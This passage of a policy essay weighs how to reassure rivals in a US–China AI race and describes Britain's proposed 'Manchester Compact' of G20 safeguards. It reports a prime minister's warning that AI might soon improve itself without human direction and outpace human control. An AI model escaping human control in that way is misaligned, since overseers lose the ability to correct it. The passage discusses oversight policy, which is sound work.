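Patell and Guest's plan for reassuring an adversary is most likely to succeed if the adversary doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that America is about to get one, or that America would use it to dominate others. An adversary that expected to catch up would also need reassurance only until it did. But if the adversary was sure that America would soon have such an advantage and meant to use it, Patell and Guest think their measures would probably not fully reassure it.

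If Washington announced that superintelligence was close and dangerous, it might persuade Beijing to take safety seriously, but also convince it that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Talk of winning the race would add to Beijing's doubts about how America would use that advantage. Patell and Guest's proposals could help with those doubts, but their scheme has never been tested at anything like this scale.

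### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to get governments to agree on safeguards without settling who leads in AI. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

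- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The proposal has some advantages over Amodei's. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and none of the four guardrails asks China to accept tighter chip controls. Britain also has less to gain from slowing either country down than the two have from slowing each other. Britain offers to share the expertise of its AI Security Institute with other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

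The institute has also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This makes its warning more believable, since an agency that wanted to promote its own services would have some reason to play down those limits. Those limits also mean that inspectors could confirm that a developer had followed the agreed methods and still be unable to promise that its system was safe.

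A suspicious rival could still find reasons to discount the plan. Britain is a close American ally, and its institute would gain influence if other countries relied on it. Burnham based his warning partly on conversations with the leaders of AI labs, including Amodei and Demis Hassabis, so it is not fully independent of the companies' warnings. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Passing the law first would be a stronger signal, though it might drive developers elsewhere.

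Washington may be a bigger obstacle than Beijing. In September, before Burnham made his proposal, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the White House would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Condon reports that later that month, after agreeing with Xi to share information about AI dangers, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A Politico story summarised by the Greek news site Enikos on 4 December also describes Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and tight deadlines as difficulties for the plan.

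Britain could still win support for the least demanding parts, such as incident reporting, given that the United States and China plan to set up a hotline. Independent checks would better help a rival decide whether to believe a warning, but they would require governments and companies to reveal more than they have so far been willing to.
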